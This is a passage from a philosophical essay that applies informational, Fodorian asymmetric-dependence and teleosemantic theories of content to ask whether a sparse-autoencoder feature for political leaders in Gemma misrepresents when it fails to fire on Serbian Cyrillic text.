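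Reliable mistakes remain a problem too. In the earlier invented example, the feature fired on all five texts about film stars. That is far above the break-even rate, so the rule adds film stars to the content and the false alarms no longer count as errors. Artiga and Sebastián give a natural example, the drone fly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. If a predator's "bee" state responds equally to both and drone flies are more common, the state is wrong most of the time. And if bees evolved to look less like typical bees, drone flies would become the better match. But the predator avoids these insects because bees sting, and that behavior would make no sense if the state represented drone flies. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that informational theories need to add something like function. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that statistical relations can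 explain misrepresentation without that addition.

Usher's other requirement, that no other state match the content better, also fits badly with sparse autoencoders. It allows only one state to represent each content, but Artiga and Sebastián point out that sight and hearing can both represent the path of the same object. Under this requirement, the two features that Chanin and colleagues found for words beginning with L could not both represent that letter. Feature 3041 would also lose its content, without itself changing, if someone trained a new autoencoder with a slightly better "political leaders" feature.

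The break-even rule has a similar defect. If the features improved in English until they fired on 99.9% of texts about their subject, and nothing else changed, the break-even rate would rise to 70%, and Serbian Cyrillic, at 65.4%, would no longer be part of the content. The features would respond to Cyrillic text exactly as before, but their failures to fire on it would no longer count as mistakes.

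This happens because the rule uses a single firing rate for everything the content covers, so unreliable firing on one form counts as a reason to exclude that form. We could instead give Serbian Cyrillic its own rate. We could then say that the feature represents political leaders in general but detects them in only 65.4% of the Serbian Cyrillic texts about them, or that it represents them only in the other three forms and its firings on those Serbian Cyrillic texts are false alarms. Both descriptions predict exactly the same firings, so no firing rate, however precise, can favour one over the other.

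## Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence

Firing rates show only what sets a feature off. Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem adds facts about which causes would stop working if another cause did. Cows set off a person's COW symbol, and occasionally a cat in poor light does too. Fodor held that the symbol means "cow", since cats set it off only because cows do, whereas cows would set it off even if cats never did. He called this one-way dependence asymmetric. He proposed the theory in *Psychosemantics* and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990).

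### The three conditions

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a symbol means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. If anything else, Y, actually causes the symbol because it is Y, then that link depends on the link from Xs, and the link from Xs does not depend on it.
3. This dependence holds at a given time, and not through history.

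These conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a symbol that fails them might still get its meaning in some other way.

Suppose a person lost the ability to recognise dogs. Foxes would then stop triggering the DOG symbol, because they triggered it only by being mistaken for dogs. If the person instead learned to tell foxes from dogs, foxes would stop triggering the symbol but dogs would still trigger it. The link from dogs to the symbol is therefore the basic one. A similar argument rules out "dog or fox" as the symbol's content. Once the person could tell the two animals apart, it would no longer be a law that dogs or foxes cause the symbol, but it would still be a law that dogs do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, this account is simplified, and Fodor explained the result differently in 1987 and 1990.

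The theory also covers causes that involve no mistake. Thinking about horses can make someone think about cows, and so can a glass of milk, but the thought is still about cows. Fodor called this the robustness of meaning. Uslu (2024) explains in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory* that Fodor treated these causes the same way as look-alikes, holding that milk sets off COW only because cows do.

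The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivated at a bell only because it had first salivated at food. That is a one-way dependence, but salivation doesn't mean "food". The dependence is historical, whereas Fodor's theory is about what would happen if someone broke a link now.

Gemma was trained mostly on English, so it may have learned to detect political leaders in English first, and its response to Russian may have developed from that. On Fodor's theory, this history wouldn't make the English response basic. If someone could remove the finished model's response to English without affecting its response to Russian, the Russian response would not depend on the English one.

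The 1990 version of the theory again gives history a small role. In the list that Uslu quotes, Fodor requires that Xs actually caused some occurrences of the symbol. This requirement is weak, because a feature meets it for the content "political leaders in any form" by firing just once on an English text about a president.

### A law with exceptions

A miss counts for much less on Fodor's theory than on a best-match theory. The second condition concerns only things that set the symbol off, and the Serbian Cyrillic sentence about Hu did not set off feature 3041. The miss could only be evidence that the feature fails the first condition, by showing that no law connects political leaders with it. But laws in psychology hold only when other things are equal. Dogs cause DOG, even though a dog hidden behind a hedge may not. So a feature can miss some, perhaps many, texts about political leaders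 and still represent political leaders.

But there is also a law for the restricted content, and it has fewer exceptions. If the feature never fires on Serbian Cyrillic texts about leaders, the second condition can't distinguish the two contents, because they differ only over texts that don't make the feature fire. We still have to ask whether Cyrillic interferes with a general law or falls outside a narrower one, which is the old question of what counts as a fair chance.

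If the feature fires on some of these texts, the two contents have different implications for those firings. The Cyrillic firings have the wrong cause under the restricted content, so they must depend on the links from the other three forms. They needn't depend on anything if the feature has the general content, because their cause is then the right one.

The link from particular words, such as "president", would be basic only if the feature's response to a paragraph about a chancellor disappeared along with its response to those words. That seems unlikely in a feature that also fires in Russian. The link from English would be basic if the model handled Russian using machinery it had built for English, so that damage to the English part stopped the feature from firing in Russian, while damage to the Russian part left its response to English intact. The link from leaders in any form would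 be basic if all the forms activated the feature through something they have in common.

The argument against "dog or fox" could also rule out this last option, the general content. If the feature stopped responding to Russian, then strictly speaking it would no longer be a law that leaders in any form activate it, but it would still be a law that leaders in English do. However, the same reasoning would show that DOG means "poodle", since the law about dogs would fail if spaniels stopped causing the symbol, while the law about poodles would still hold.

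Fodor guards against this with the phrase "because it is Y" in the second condition. Spaniels set off DOG because they are dogs, not because they are spaniels. So for feature 3041 we need to know whether a Russian text sets it off because it is about political leaders, or because it is about political leaders in Russian. That depends on how the different forms reach the feature.

### Separate routes

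The most damaging objection to the theory is that it can assign a symbol the wrong meaning by picking out an intermediate cause instead of the thing itself. Suppose that dogs trigger the symbol DOG only by producing one kind of image on the retina. If dogs changed their appearance, they would stop triggering the symbol, but the image would still trigger it. If the image stopped triggering the symbol, dogs would stop too. The link from dogs therefore depends on the link from the image, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the symbol means the image.

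Real people have several routes to DOG, including looks and sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this only changes the problem. Here is what happens with two routes:

| What breaks | Do dogs still cause DOG? | Does the look? | Does the bark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs no longer look or sound as they did | no | yes | yes |
| The look no longer causes DOG | yes, by their bark | no | yes |
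| The bark no longer causes DOG | yes, by their look | yes | no |

A link is basic only if breaking it breaks all the others. No link in the table meets this condition. Breaking the link from dogs leaves the links from both appearances working, and breaking the link from either appearance leaves the other two links working. Fodor's conditions therefore give the symbol no content.

Scripts may work in the same way. Suppose four separate detectors feed feature 3041, for English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. If any one detector fails, the other three still work. The theory then gives the feature neither general nor restricted content, and unless the feature has content for some other reason, its failure to activate can't be a mistake.

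Having the four forms first come together in a shared stage of the network doesn't obviously help. Breaking the connection between that stage and the feature would stop all four from activating the feature at once. But the shared stage then plays the same role as the single image on the retina, and the feature seems to represent activity in that stage. Most active features stay the same when Serbian changes script, so Gemma probably shares a good deal of processing between the scripts, though this doesn't show how the forms reach any one feature.

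### An open-ended set of appearances

Fodor replied, in a passage Boghossian quotes at length in *Naturalizing Content*, that nobody can list the appearances on which the link from cows is supposed to depend. A farmer can tell that a cow is nearby from a smell, a hoofprint, a gap in the hedge or a neighbour's complaint. Given suitable background beliefs, just about anything could lead someone to think of a cow. The rival content would have to be "this image, or that smell, or that complaint, or ...", without end, and Fodor held that a simple symbol can't mean an unfinished list. The items have only one thing in common, which is that they can indicate a cow.

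In his later work, Fodor takes a similar view of whatever connects a thing to its symbol. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains, people's knowledge of how dogs look and sound keeps DOG connected to dogs, but Fodor regarded this as a fact of engineering. To have the concept, a person must have a mind that responds to doghood, by whatever means.

The reply suggests a distinction among features. Some may respond to a fixed list of words, as a simple keyword filter containing "president", "predsednik" and "председник" does. We could replace the filter's label with the list and lose nothing, and a word that isn't on the list is outside the filter's content.

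Other features may fire on forms that are new to the model. Suppose a prompt defines "blick" as a head of state, and a feature then fires on "the blick resigned after the vote". Any string of letters could have had the same effect with the right explanation, so "political leaders" describes what the feature responds to, and no list of strings does. Scripts are then more like the farmer's clues, and the feature's content doesn't change if one of them fails to activate it.

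Karne's four forms can't show which kind of feature 3041 is. All four are ordinary ways of writing that almost certainly appeared in Gemma's training data, so a feature could fire on all of them from a memorised list.

Open-endedness rules out a list of forms as a feature's content, but it doesn't rule out exceptions. A feature might fire on "blick" once a prompt has given the word a meaning, and on misspellings and text in an invented alphabet, yet never fire on Serbian Cyrillic. "Political leaders, except in Serbian Cyrillic" would describe this feature, and that content is as open-ended as "political leaders". Still, the exception would be odd in a feature that fires on so many unfamiliar forms, so we would have more reason to suspect a fault in the route from Serbian Cyrillic to the feature.

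Boghossian doubts the reply and also uses its main premise against Fodor. If suitable beliefs can lead someone from any appearance to the thought of a cow, they can also lead someone to that thought from any animal that isn't a cow. Someone in Australia might take a currawong for a magpie because they believe Australia has no currawongs, or because the Pope has declared this bird a magpie. On Boghossian's reading, Fodor needs a possible situation in which only magpies trigger MAGPIE. To describe that situation, we would have to exclude every belief that could mislead someone, and there are endlessly many of those too. We also couldn't exclude them without mentioning their content, which the theory is supposed to explain.

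A language model's context raises the same problem. If an explanation in the prompt can make a feature fire on "blick", then a prompt that falsely introduces a gardener as the president can probably make the same feature fire on the gardener.

The reply also has a gap. There are endlessly many appearances, but each sets off feature 3041 through the feature's score, so every other link depends on the link between the score and the feature. As on the best-match theories, the feature seems to represent its own score unless we add that only causes outside the system count. Boghossian goes on to read the theory this way.

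Philosophers disagree about what could justify this addition. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both of Fodor's reasons for thinking that symbols don't mean sensory stimulation. More recently, Schulte (2018) proposed that a perceptual state represents an outside object only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Such a mechanism keeps the result steady while the appearance changes, so a friend who walks away doesn't seem to shrink. A network that treats the same word alike in two alphabets would have a similar mechanism. But *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing an earlier proposal by Dretske in this way, and that a further condition Schulte added to deal with a disjunction problem is ad hoc.

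### Setting the feature by hand

The second condition applies to every cause of the symbol that isn't an X, but Adams and Aizawa found some that don't seem to depend on Xs causing it. Uslu reports their example of electrodes in the brain, which could produce the pattern of activity that makes up someone's COW symbol, as perhaps could a blow to the head. The electrodes would still work if cows never set off the symbol again, so if such causes count, hardly any symbol meets the condition.

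Researchers do the equivalent whenever they activate a feature artificially, which would work even if no text could set the feature off.

The condition could be repaired by counting only causes that reach the feature through the model's input. For a brain, it's hard to say which causes are normal without mentioning what the brain's states are about, but a language model's input is simply a sequence of tokens. This repair is better than counting only causes that actually operate. That would exclude an electrode that nobody has implanted, but it would also implausibly mean that a feature labelled "deception" could lose its content the first time a researcher switched it on by hand. Counting only causes that come through the input still includes any meaningless string of tokens that happens to activate the feature, and such a string might do so whether or not texts about leaders do.

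In *Robustness without asymmetry*, Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) object to the theory on different grounds. They argue that "the disjunction problem" names several related problems, and that we shouldn't assume one solution fits them all. An account of error, for example, needn't explain why a thought about cows is still about cows when a thought about horses prompted it. Their title suggests that a symbol might keep its meaning across these different causes without the one-way dependence. Suppose feature 3041 fires on articles about bishops because of a separate quirk in the weights, which would remain if the feature stopped firing on leaders. It seems natural to call these firings false alarms, but under Fodor's second condition the feature wouldn't represent leaders at all. Misses are arguably another of these related problems, and the second condition wasn't designed to handle them.

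Sometimes two causes' links to a symbol depend on each other equally. People once could not distinguish jadeite from nephrite and called both of them jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering their JADE symbol would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa, so neither link is basic. The word surely meant "jade", which covers both minerals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this content fails the theory's test too, because breaking either mineral's link would break the link from jade.

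The same difficulty could arise for a feature that can't distinguish texts about real presidents from texts about fictional ones. But the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian sentence share no tokens, so a network can easily respond to one without the other. The objection is therefore weak in the Serbian case, but it would affect many other labels.

### Does the dependence presuppose meaning?

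Fodor wanted to explain why a pattern of brain activity means "dog" by the fact that foxes can set it off only because dogs can. But the obvious explanation for that fact is that the pattern already means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, which uses the meaning to explain the dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who have made this objection.

There is a better answer for look-alikes. Uslu reports Antony and Levine's point that a cow on a dark night can project the same pattern of light onto the retina as a horse, so both animals cause HORSE by the same route. Anything that blocks this route stops both from causing HORSE, and we can say so without mentioning meaning. Similarly, if texts about film stars set off feature 3041 because they share tokens and earlier activity (crowds, speeches, scandals) with texts about leaders, then the same weights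 let both kinds of text set it off. This answer doesn't work for milk and cows, which don't resemble each other in this way, so a link from milk to COW might well survive if cows stopped setting off the symbol.

The same complaint applies to how we decide which links are easier to break. Fodor disliked analysing laws in terms of possible worlds but sometimes did so himself. In those terms, COW means "cow" if there is a world in which only cows set it off, and that world is closer to ours than any in which some other things set it off and cows don't. Boghossian asks how we should measure closeness. Fodor considered water and XYZ, a substance we can't tell apart from it. He argued that a world where people use WATER only for XYZ is further away than one where they use it only for H2O, because we would have to change their intentions as well as their ability to tell the two apart. But perhaps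 a tiny change to the tissue in our noses would let us smell XYZ, while nothing so simple would let us identify H2O. The XYZ world could then be closer if we measured only physical changes. To get the right answer, we would have to give extra weight to the change in people's intentions, which already have content.

Language models seem to have an advantage here, because we could measure closeness by the number of weights that would have to change. In an invented example, suppose that feature 3041 responds to five kinds of text, and that a researcher could remove each response separately. Removing the response takes 10 weight changes for film stars, 20 for leaders in Serbian Cyrillic, 100 for leaders in Latin-script Serbian, 200 for Russian and 500 for English.

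| Proposed content | Changes that leave only this | Changes that remove this and leave something else | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, in any form | 10 | 820 | yes |
| Leaders, except in Serbian Cyrillic | 30 | 800 | yes |
| Leaders, in English | 330 | 500 | yes |
| Leaders, in Serbian Cyrillic | 810 | 20 | no |

So the measure doesn't rely on intentions, but it also doesn't single out one content. Film stars would also fail, correctly, but the general content, the restricted content, and a content that covers only English all pass. A strong link is hard to remove, so any category that includes the strongest one has a good chance of passing. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan raises Quine's rabbit problem against both informational and teleological theories, and concludes that none of them picks out one precise content.

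Boghossian argues that Fodor needs a stricter condition: the symbol should mean whatever is its only cause in the closest world where it has just one. In the example, that world is only 10 changes away, and the remaining cause is political leaders in any form. This seems to support the general content, but it depends on counting leaders in four written forms as one cause. If "leaders or film stars" also counted as one cause, the condition would select that content with no changes needed.

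## Teleosemantic theories: what the feature was selected for

Teleosemantic theories explain a feature's content by how the feature came to be there, whereas informational theories and Fodor's theory explain it by what makes the feature fire, or what would still make it fire if some links failed. In teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its own function or on the functions of the systems that produce and use it, and an error is a failure to perform such a function.

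### Functions and malfunctions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains the difference by history. Pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals have hearts today, and the noise was a side effect. On this "etiological" account, a thing's function is what things of its type were selected for doing.

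A thing can have such a function without being able to perform it. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is what earlier pineal glands did. We can therefore call the gland defective. Functions can also lapse, as with emus, which descend from birds that flew but whose wings no longer have the function of flight. For this reason, some philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions.

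Many teleosemanticists accept that the selection process can be learning as well as natural selection, provided the explanation doesn't rely on anyone's intentions, since intentions already have content.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves across its field of vision. In the wild this is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at an airgun pellet. Some state in its brain links what it sees to the movement of its tongue. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if that state represents flies or food, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

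Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, in this case the one that catches prey. Its function is to feed the frog, and in the past it succeeded only when there was food where the frog snapped. On Millikan's theory the state therefore represents food, and it can do so without being a reliable sign of food. Similarly, when a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, so long as there was danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile.

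Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. Evolution selected the frog's visual system for responding to certain causes. It couldn't have selected the system for detecting nutritious things, because frogs can't see whether something is nutritious. On Neander's theory, the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, so the frog is right about the pellet. A frog can still make mistakes, as when one with brain damage snaps at the experimenter's hand.

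Paul Pietroski's invented species, the kimu, shows the difference between the two theories more clearly. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf in that direction, while on Neander's theory it represents red. Pietroski points out that a kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

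A feature could easily be in the same position. Suppose one responds only to datelines such as "BEIJING —", and this helps the model predict political news. The feature's content would be "political news" on Millikan's theory and "datelines" on Neander's, and a labeller might choose either as the label.

Millikan's theory can put too much into a state's content. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, quotes Neander's example of a male hoverfly chasing a female. His ancestors' chases led to offspring only if the female was fertile and survived long enough to lay eggs, so Millikan's theory seems to include all of this in the content. Neander's own theory can instead pick a content too close to the animal, because the nearest cause of the frog's state is a pattern on its retina. Neander replies that the visual system responds to the pattern as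 a means of responding to the thing outside, and not the other way round. Bergman reports that many critics think this reply fails.

### Whether silence can be an error

Most of the discussion has been about false alarms like the one the pellet causes. In the basic version of teleosemantics that Bergman sets out, a state has the content p if a standard set by its history requires it to occur *only if* p. A frog that sits still while a fly goes past misses a meal but doesn't violate this standard, because the state did not occur and so nothing in the frog was false.

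An inactive feature can misrepresent if inactivity is itself one of the states that carry content. In later work, Dretske said that a system represents a property by going into different states for the property's different values, as a petrol gauge does. A needle at zero represents an empty tank, and it is wrong if the tank is half full. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) treat edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex the same way. They hold that such a cell misrepresents both when it fires without an edge and when it fails to fire at one.

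A language model seems more like the gauge than the frog, because the later layers receive an activation vector at every token, whether its component along feature 3041's direction is large, small or zero. If a low value leads those layers to process the text as being about something else, a low value on the Cyrillic sentence about Hu can misrepresent the text. If low values have no effect on them, the feature may have failed to do its job by not giving them useful input, but it hasn't misrepresented the text.

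### Learned functions

A model has to learn its features, whereas frogs inherit their snapping reflex. Dretske's 1988 theory was about learning by reward. If a pigeon gets grain for pecking when a green light is on, the rewards connect pecking to a brain state that already responds to the light. From then on, the light triggers the state and the state triggers a peck, so Dretske called the state the triggering cause of the peck. The structuring cause is the earlier fact that the state indicated the light, which explains why training connected that state to pecking rather than another. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light.

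Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that this leaves Dretske with a dilemma. If a state indicates only what it perfectly correlates with during learning, hardly any real case of learning meets the standard. If a looser correlation is enough, the state indicates many things at once. A bird's feeding state might correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, each of which also correlates with the reward. Likewise, while Gemma was learning, activity along feature 3041's direction probably correlated with English text about leaders, text about leaders in any language and text about politics in general, and each correlation could have helped the model predict text.

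Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a broader account of where functions come from. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the three processes that Shea says can stabilise a behaviour because of its results: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of the individual system, and learning from feedback. On his account, a state's content depends on which of its relations to the world explains the system's success at the stabilised task.

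Feature 3041's correlation with leaders in English text probably explains most of its past successes, because most of the text was English. A correlation with leaders in general explains those successes and the Russian ones too, so it seems to be the better explanation. But a correlation with "leaders in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian" also explains all of these successes, unless the feature helped with some Serbian Cyrillic text too.

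### Does gradient descent select?

All of this assumes that training a network is enough like selection. Google trained Gemma by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's prediction error on some texts, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Leaving out the refinements that real training uses, a weight ends up at

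w_T = w_0 − η Σ_t g_t

Here w_0 is the weight's random starting value, η is the step size, and g_t is the slope of the error with respect to that weight at step t. The final weight is its starting value plus a very large number of small changes, each produced by particular texts.

Gradient descent adjusts a single model rather than selecting among competing ones, and it calculates which change would help before making it. In evolution, mutations arise at random and persist if the organisms that carry them do well.

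I don't think this shows that trained features lack functions, but the two processes are alike only up to a point.

 

Training most resembles natural selection in what it keeps. Later steps weaken a response that increases the error and keep or strengthen one that reduces it. Some philosophers of biology count this kind of selective retention as selection, even when nothing reproduces. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training a form of artificial selection and hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the error. But not every effect of the weights is a function. If feature 3041 responds to bishops only because the model uses some of the same weights to process bishops and presidents, that response may be a side effect, like the noise a heart makes.

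Even if training gives a model functions, they may be the wrong kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that next-token prediction succeeds when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. They find a better standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this later stage of training, people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and the model is rewarded for giving the kind of answer they prefer. A false answer is then a failure at something the model learned to do. They conclude that models trained in this way can have states that are about the world, but they are less sure about models that have only learned to predict text.

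Other philosophers use teleosemantics for different parts of the problem. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) trace the meaning of an imaginary credit-scoring network's "high risk" verdict to the causal history of its training, and use function to explain what makes the network apply that verdict to a particular person. Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's work to the words a model produces and concludes that they are meaningful, but this would not settle what any feature inside the model represents.

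*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that language models learn by predicting text rather than through the physical action, social life or search for truth that many theories of meaning require. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only in a system that already uses its states as guides, so it can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything.

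The objection about text matters less for feature 3041 than for a model's claims about the world, because both of the feature's proposed contents are kinds of text. Tracking a text's subject helps predict the next word, so ordinary training could give a feature the function of tracking it.

### What the rare Cyrillic text could have done

The sum of pushes in the formula can be split by language and script, with one part for English text, another for Serbian Cyrillic, and so on. The Serbian Cyrillic part was probably small, since Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web. But even 0.07% of a trillion-token collection is 700 million tokens. Texts that a model already predicts well also push the weights less, so an unfamiliar form can have a disproportionately large influence. Karne did not trace which texts shaped feature 3041.

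What the feature represents depends on what its direction did during training when the text was about political leaders in Serbian Cyrillic:

| Activity on these texts during training | Content on Millikan's theory | Content on Neander's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes active, which improved predictions | general | general |
| Never active | general | restricted |
| Active at first, but made predictions worse, so training suppressed it | restricted | restricted |

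The theories disagree only if the direction was never active on such texts. In that case, Millikan's theory gives the feature general content as long as the later layers needed only the subject. There is some reason to think they did, because the feature fires in both English and Russian, which use different alphabets, so later layers would need other information about the language to turn its activity into suitable words. If they get that information elsewhere, the script doesn't affect whether the feature helps them.

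On Neander's theory, training couldn't have selected a response that never happened, just as evolution couldn't have selected the frog's visual system for detecting nutrition. The case is less clear for a model than for a frog, because gradient descent can push the weights towards a response before the model has it. The Cyrillic text might have pushed the weights towards general content throughout training without ever producing the response. Under an etiological theory, those pushes can't give the feature its function, because the function has to come from something the feature did.

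Neander's theory can also be read differently here, because it covers responses to things within a pathway's receptive field, the part of the scene that the pathway responds to. A frog doesn't respond to a fly behind its back, but this isn't an error and doesn't narrow what the frog's state represents. If Serbian Cyrillic is similarly outside the feature's reach, the feature could have general content and still make no error by not activating on it. But a script isn't a region of a scene, and the Cyrillic tokens do reach the model, so it is unclear how far the comparison holds.

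If training suppressed the feature's response to Serbian Cyrillic, both theories give the feature restricted content, because not responding was useful. This could happen in a late layer if activity along the direction promoted words in the wrong alphabet. Without some such benefit, "except in Serbian Cyrillic" is not part of the feature's function, just as thumping is not part of the heart's.

For most of the features Karne tested at layer 53, the direction was probably active on some of these texts, since the features now fire on about two thirds of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences. If that activity also improved predictions, both theories give those features general content. Feature 3041 might be an exception.

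### The second training run

The function discussed so far belongs to a direction in Gemma's activations. The sparse autoencoder's output for the feature came later and played no part in Gemma's training, so it has no function in Gemma.

The feature's output does have a function in the autoencoder. The decoder uses it, and succeeds if the activation vector contains a good deal of the feature's direction. On Millikan's theory, the output therefore represents something about Gemma's activity, not about the text. Neander's theory gives much the same result, because the encoder responds to activation vectors and its training never rewarded it for tracking a text's topic. If Gemma's activity on the Cyrillic sentence contained little of the direction, zero was the correct output, even if Gemma had failed to recognize the topic.

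People can also give a thing a function by using it for a purpose. An auditor who uses the feature to detect text about political leaders gives it that function, just as a manufacturer gives a petrol gauge its function. By that standard, the feature's inactivity on the Cyrillic sentence is a failure. But the standard comes from the auditor's intentions, so it can't show what Gemma represents.

### Fodor's objection from indeterminacy

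Fodor (1990) argued that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. Suppose that flies are the only small, dark, moving things around a frog's pond. Snapping at flies then has the same benefits as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so selection can't favor one over the other. We can describe the frog's function either way, so the function doesn't determine whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

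The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping always occur together, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This rules out side effects, but it doesn't settle whether the frog represents flies or dark specks. The frog's ancestors caught food by responding to dark specks, and they survived because the specks were food, so both properties helped to cause their success. Neander's theory deals with this by counting only the properties that the visual system can respond to.

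Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two sources of the problem, using the example of neurons that guide a dragonfly towards its prey. "Horizontal" indeterminacy is between stages of the causal chain, such as the mosquito and the light it casts on the dragonfly's eye. Millikan's theory can handle this, because the light explains why the neurons fire but not why the dragonfly then gets a meal. "Vertical" indeterminacy is between properties of the mosquito itself, which is small, nutritious and not poisonous. All three properties help to explain the meal, so looking at the systems that use the neurons' signal doesn't determine which property the signal represents. Artiga's solution combines Millikan's approach with one by Manolo Martínez.

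Martínez observed that the choice between the frog's possible contents is a choice between two quantities, as Bergman explains. In an invented example, a frog's state occurs 100 times, 95 times at small, dark, moving things, of which 57 are food worth one unit each:

| Proposed content | Chance of being true when it occurs | Average value when true |
|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing | 95% | 0.6 |
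| Food | 57% | 1 |

The basic theory doesn't specify whether to favor the modest content, which is true more often, or the ambitious content, which is more useful when it is true.

For feature 3041, these quantities don't favour the restricted content. The general content covers every text that the restricted one covers, so it is true at least as often when the feature fires. If the later layers need only the subject, a true firing is also about equally useful on either reading. However, neither quantity includes the times the feature doesn't fire, and those cases made the restricted content attractive.

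The feature has a chain like the frog's. Its direction responds to certain words. Those words indicate that the text is about political leaders, which makes certain other words likely to come next, and predicting those words reduces the model's error. If we follow Millikan's approach to the end of the chain, the feature's content becomes something like "text in which words about government are likely to come next", rather than anything about leaders. An article about a bishop might fit that description.

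Bergman would accept that some states have no single determinate content, and compares this to vagueness. There may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but "bald" still has a meaning. Bergman's main evidence is that Millikan and Neander can't agree on what a correct theory should say about the frog. Indeterminacy is a reasonable view of frogs, and it may be right for features. If it is, an auditor would have to accept that some cases where a feature doesn't activate are neither errors nor correct responses.

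### A model without a history

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks and acts just as Davidson would, but has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. On an etiological theory, his organs have no functions and his brain states represent nothing. Many people find this hard to believe.

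The equivalent for a language model is a file of random numbers that happens to match Gemma's weights exactly. An ordinary downloaded copy is different, because its weights come from the trained model. The accidental model would give the same answers as Gemma, and a sparse autoencoder would find the same features in it. Feature 3041 would fail to activate on the same Cyrillic sentence. But if content requires a history of selection, the feature would represent political leaders in Gemma and nothing in the accidental model.

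Dretske defended this kind of result by imagining that a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol. He argued that the gauge isn't failing to do anything, because nobody designed it to measure anything, even though we would be tempted to call it broken. Millikan and Neander add that our intuitions about Swampman may be no better a guide than the intuitions of someone in 1700 about whether a liquid that looked like water was water.

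Landau and Keren report that Shea gives a less severe answer, on which Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it once he starts to interact with his surroundings and learn from feedback. The accidental copy of Gemma's states could acquire content in the same way if someone trained the copy further, but they might never do so if its weights stay fixed.

Autoencoders can find features with plausible labels even in networks with random weights. A theory based on history correctly implies that these features have no content, and so cannot misrepresent anything, because nothing selected them. But it also implies that no test of a finished model can establish content by itself. Features in two models could be inactive on exactly the same texts, and the inactivity could be an error in only one model because the two were trained differently.

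### Looking forward instead of back

Buckner proposes to base content on future learning instead of past selection. On this theory, a state represents whatever it would indicate better if the system revised it to correct errors. Suppose someone mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. They expect quacking and feathers, and when these don't appear, they learn to give more weight to quacking next time. Their state represents ducks, even though it still responds to decoys, because further corrections would make it a better indicator of ducks.

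The learner doesn't need to know where this process leads. Each correction only compares what the learner expected with what happened, so the theory doesn't need backward causation or a teacher who already knows the right content. A single revision can be a mistake, because content depends on where the revisions would tend to settle in that environment.

On Buckner's theory, frogs don't have this kind of content if they keep snapping at pellets no matter how often they get one. A released language model may be in the same position, because its weights no longer change. During training, though, it constantly learned from its errors in predicting the next token, which is the kind of learning Buckner has in mind. It would be strange if its features had content until release and then lost it. One could avoid this by asking what a feature would come to indicate if training resumed, whether or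 not anyone intends to resume it.

If more training on Serbian Cyrillic made feature 3041 fire on texts about leaders in that script, its content would be general, and its current failure to fire on them would be a shortcoming that learning could fix. If the feature still did not fire and the model developed a separate one for Cyrillic, it would be more plausible that the content of feature 3041 is restricted to other scripts. The result could also depend on the training text, since Buckner ties content to an environment. Training on a collection with almost no Serbian Cyrillic might never correct the feature.

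Karne's comparison of model sizes does not clearly show how the feature would change with further training. In larger Gemma models, more of the features stay the same when the script changes, but the late layers differ more between scripts. Comparing models of different sizes is also a poor substitute for training one model further, which could change the same feature in either direction.

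## What later layers do with the feature

A model's training history is hard to recover, but anyone with access to the finished model can test what its later layers do with a feature. On theories like Millikan's, which focus on the systems that use a state, how later layers use the feature matters more than what makes it fire. If the layers after layer 53 use activity in feature 3041 as a sign of political leaders in any script, that is evidence that the feature represents political leaders in general, even if it doesn't fire on some of the relevant text.

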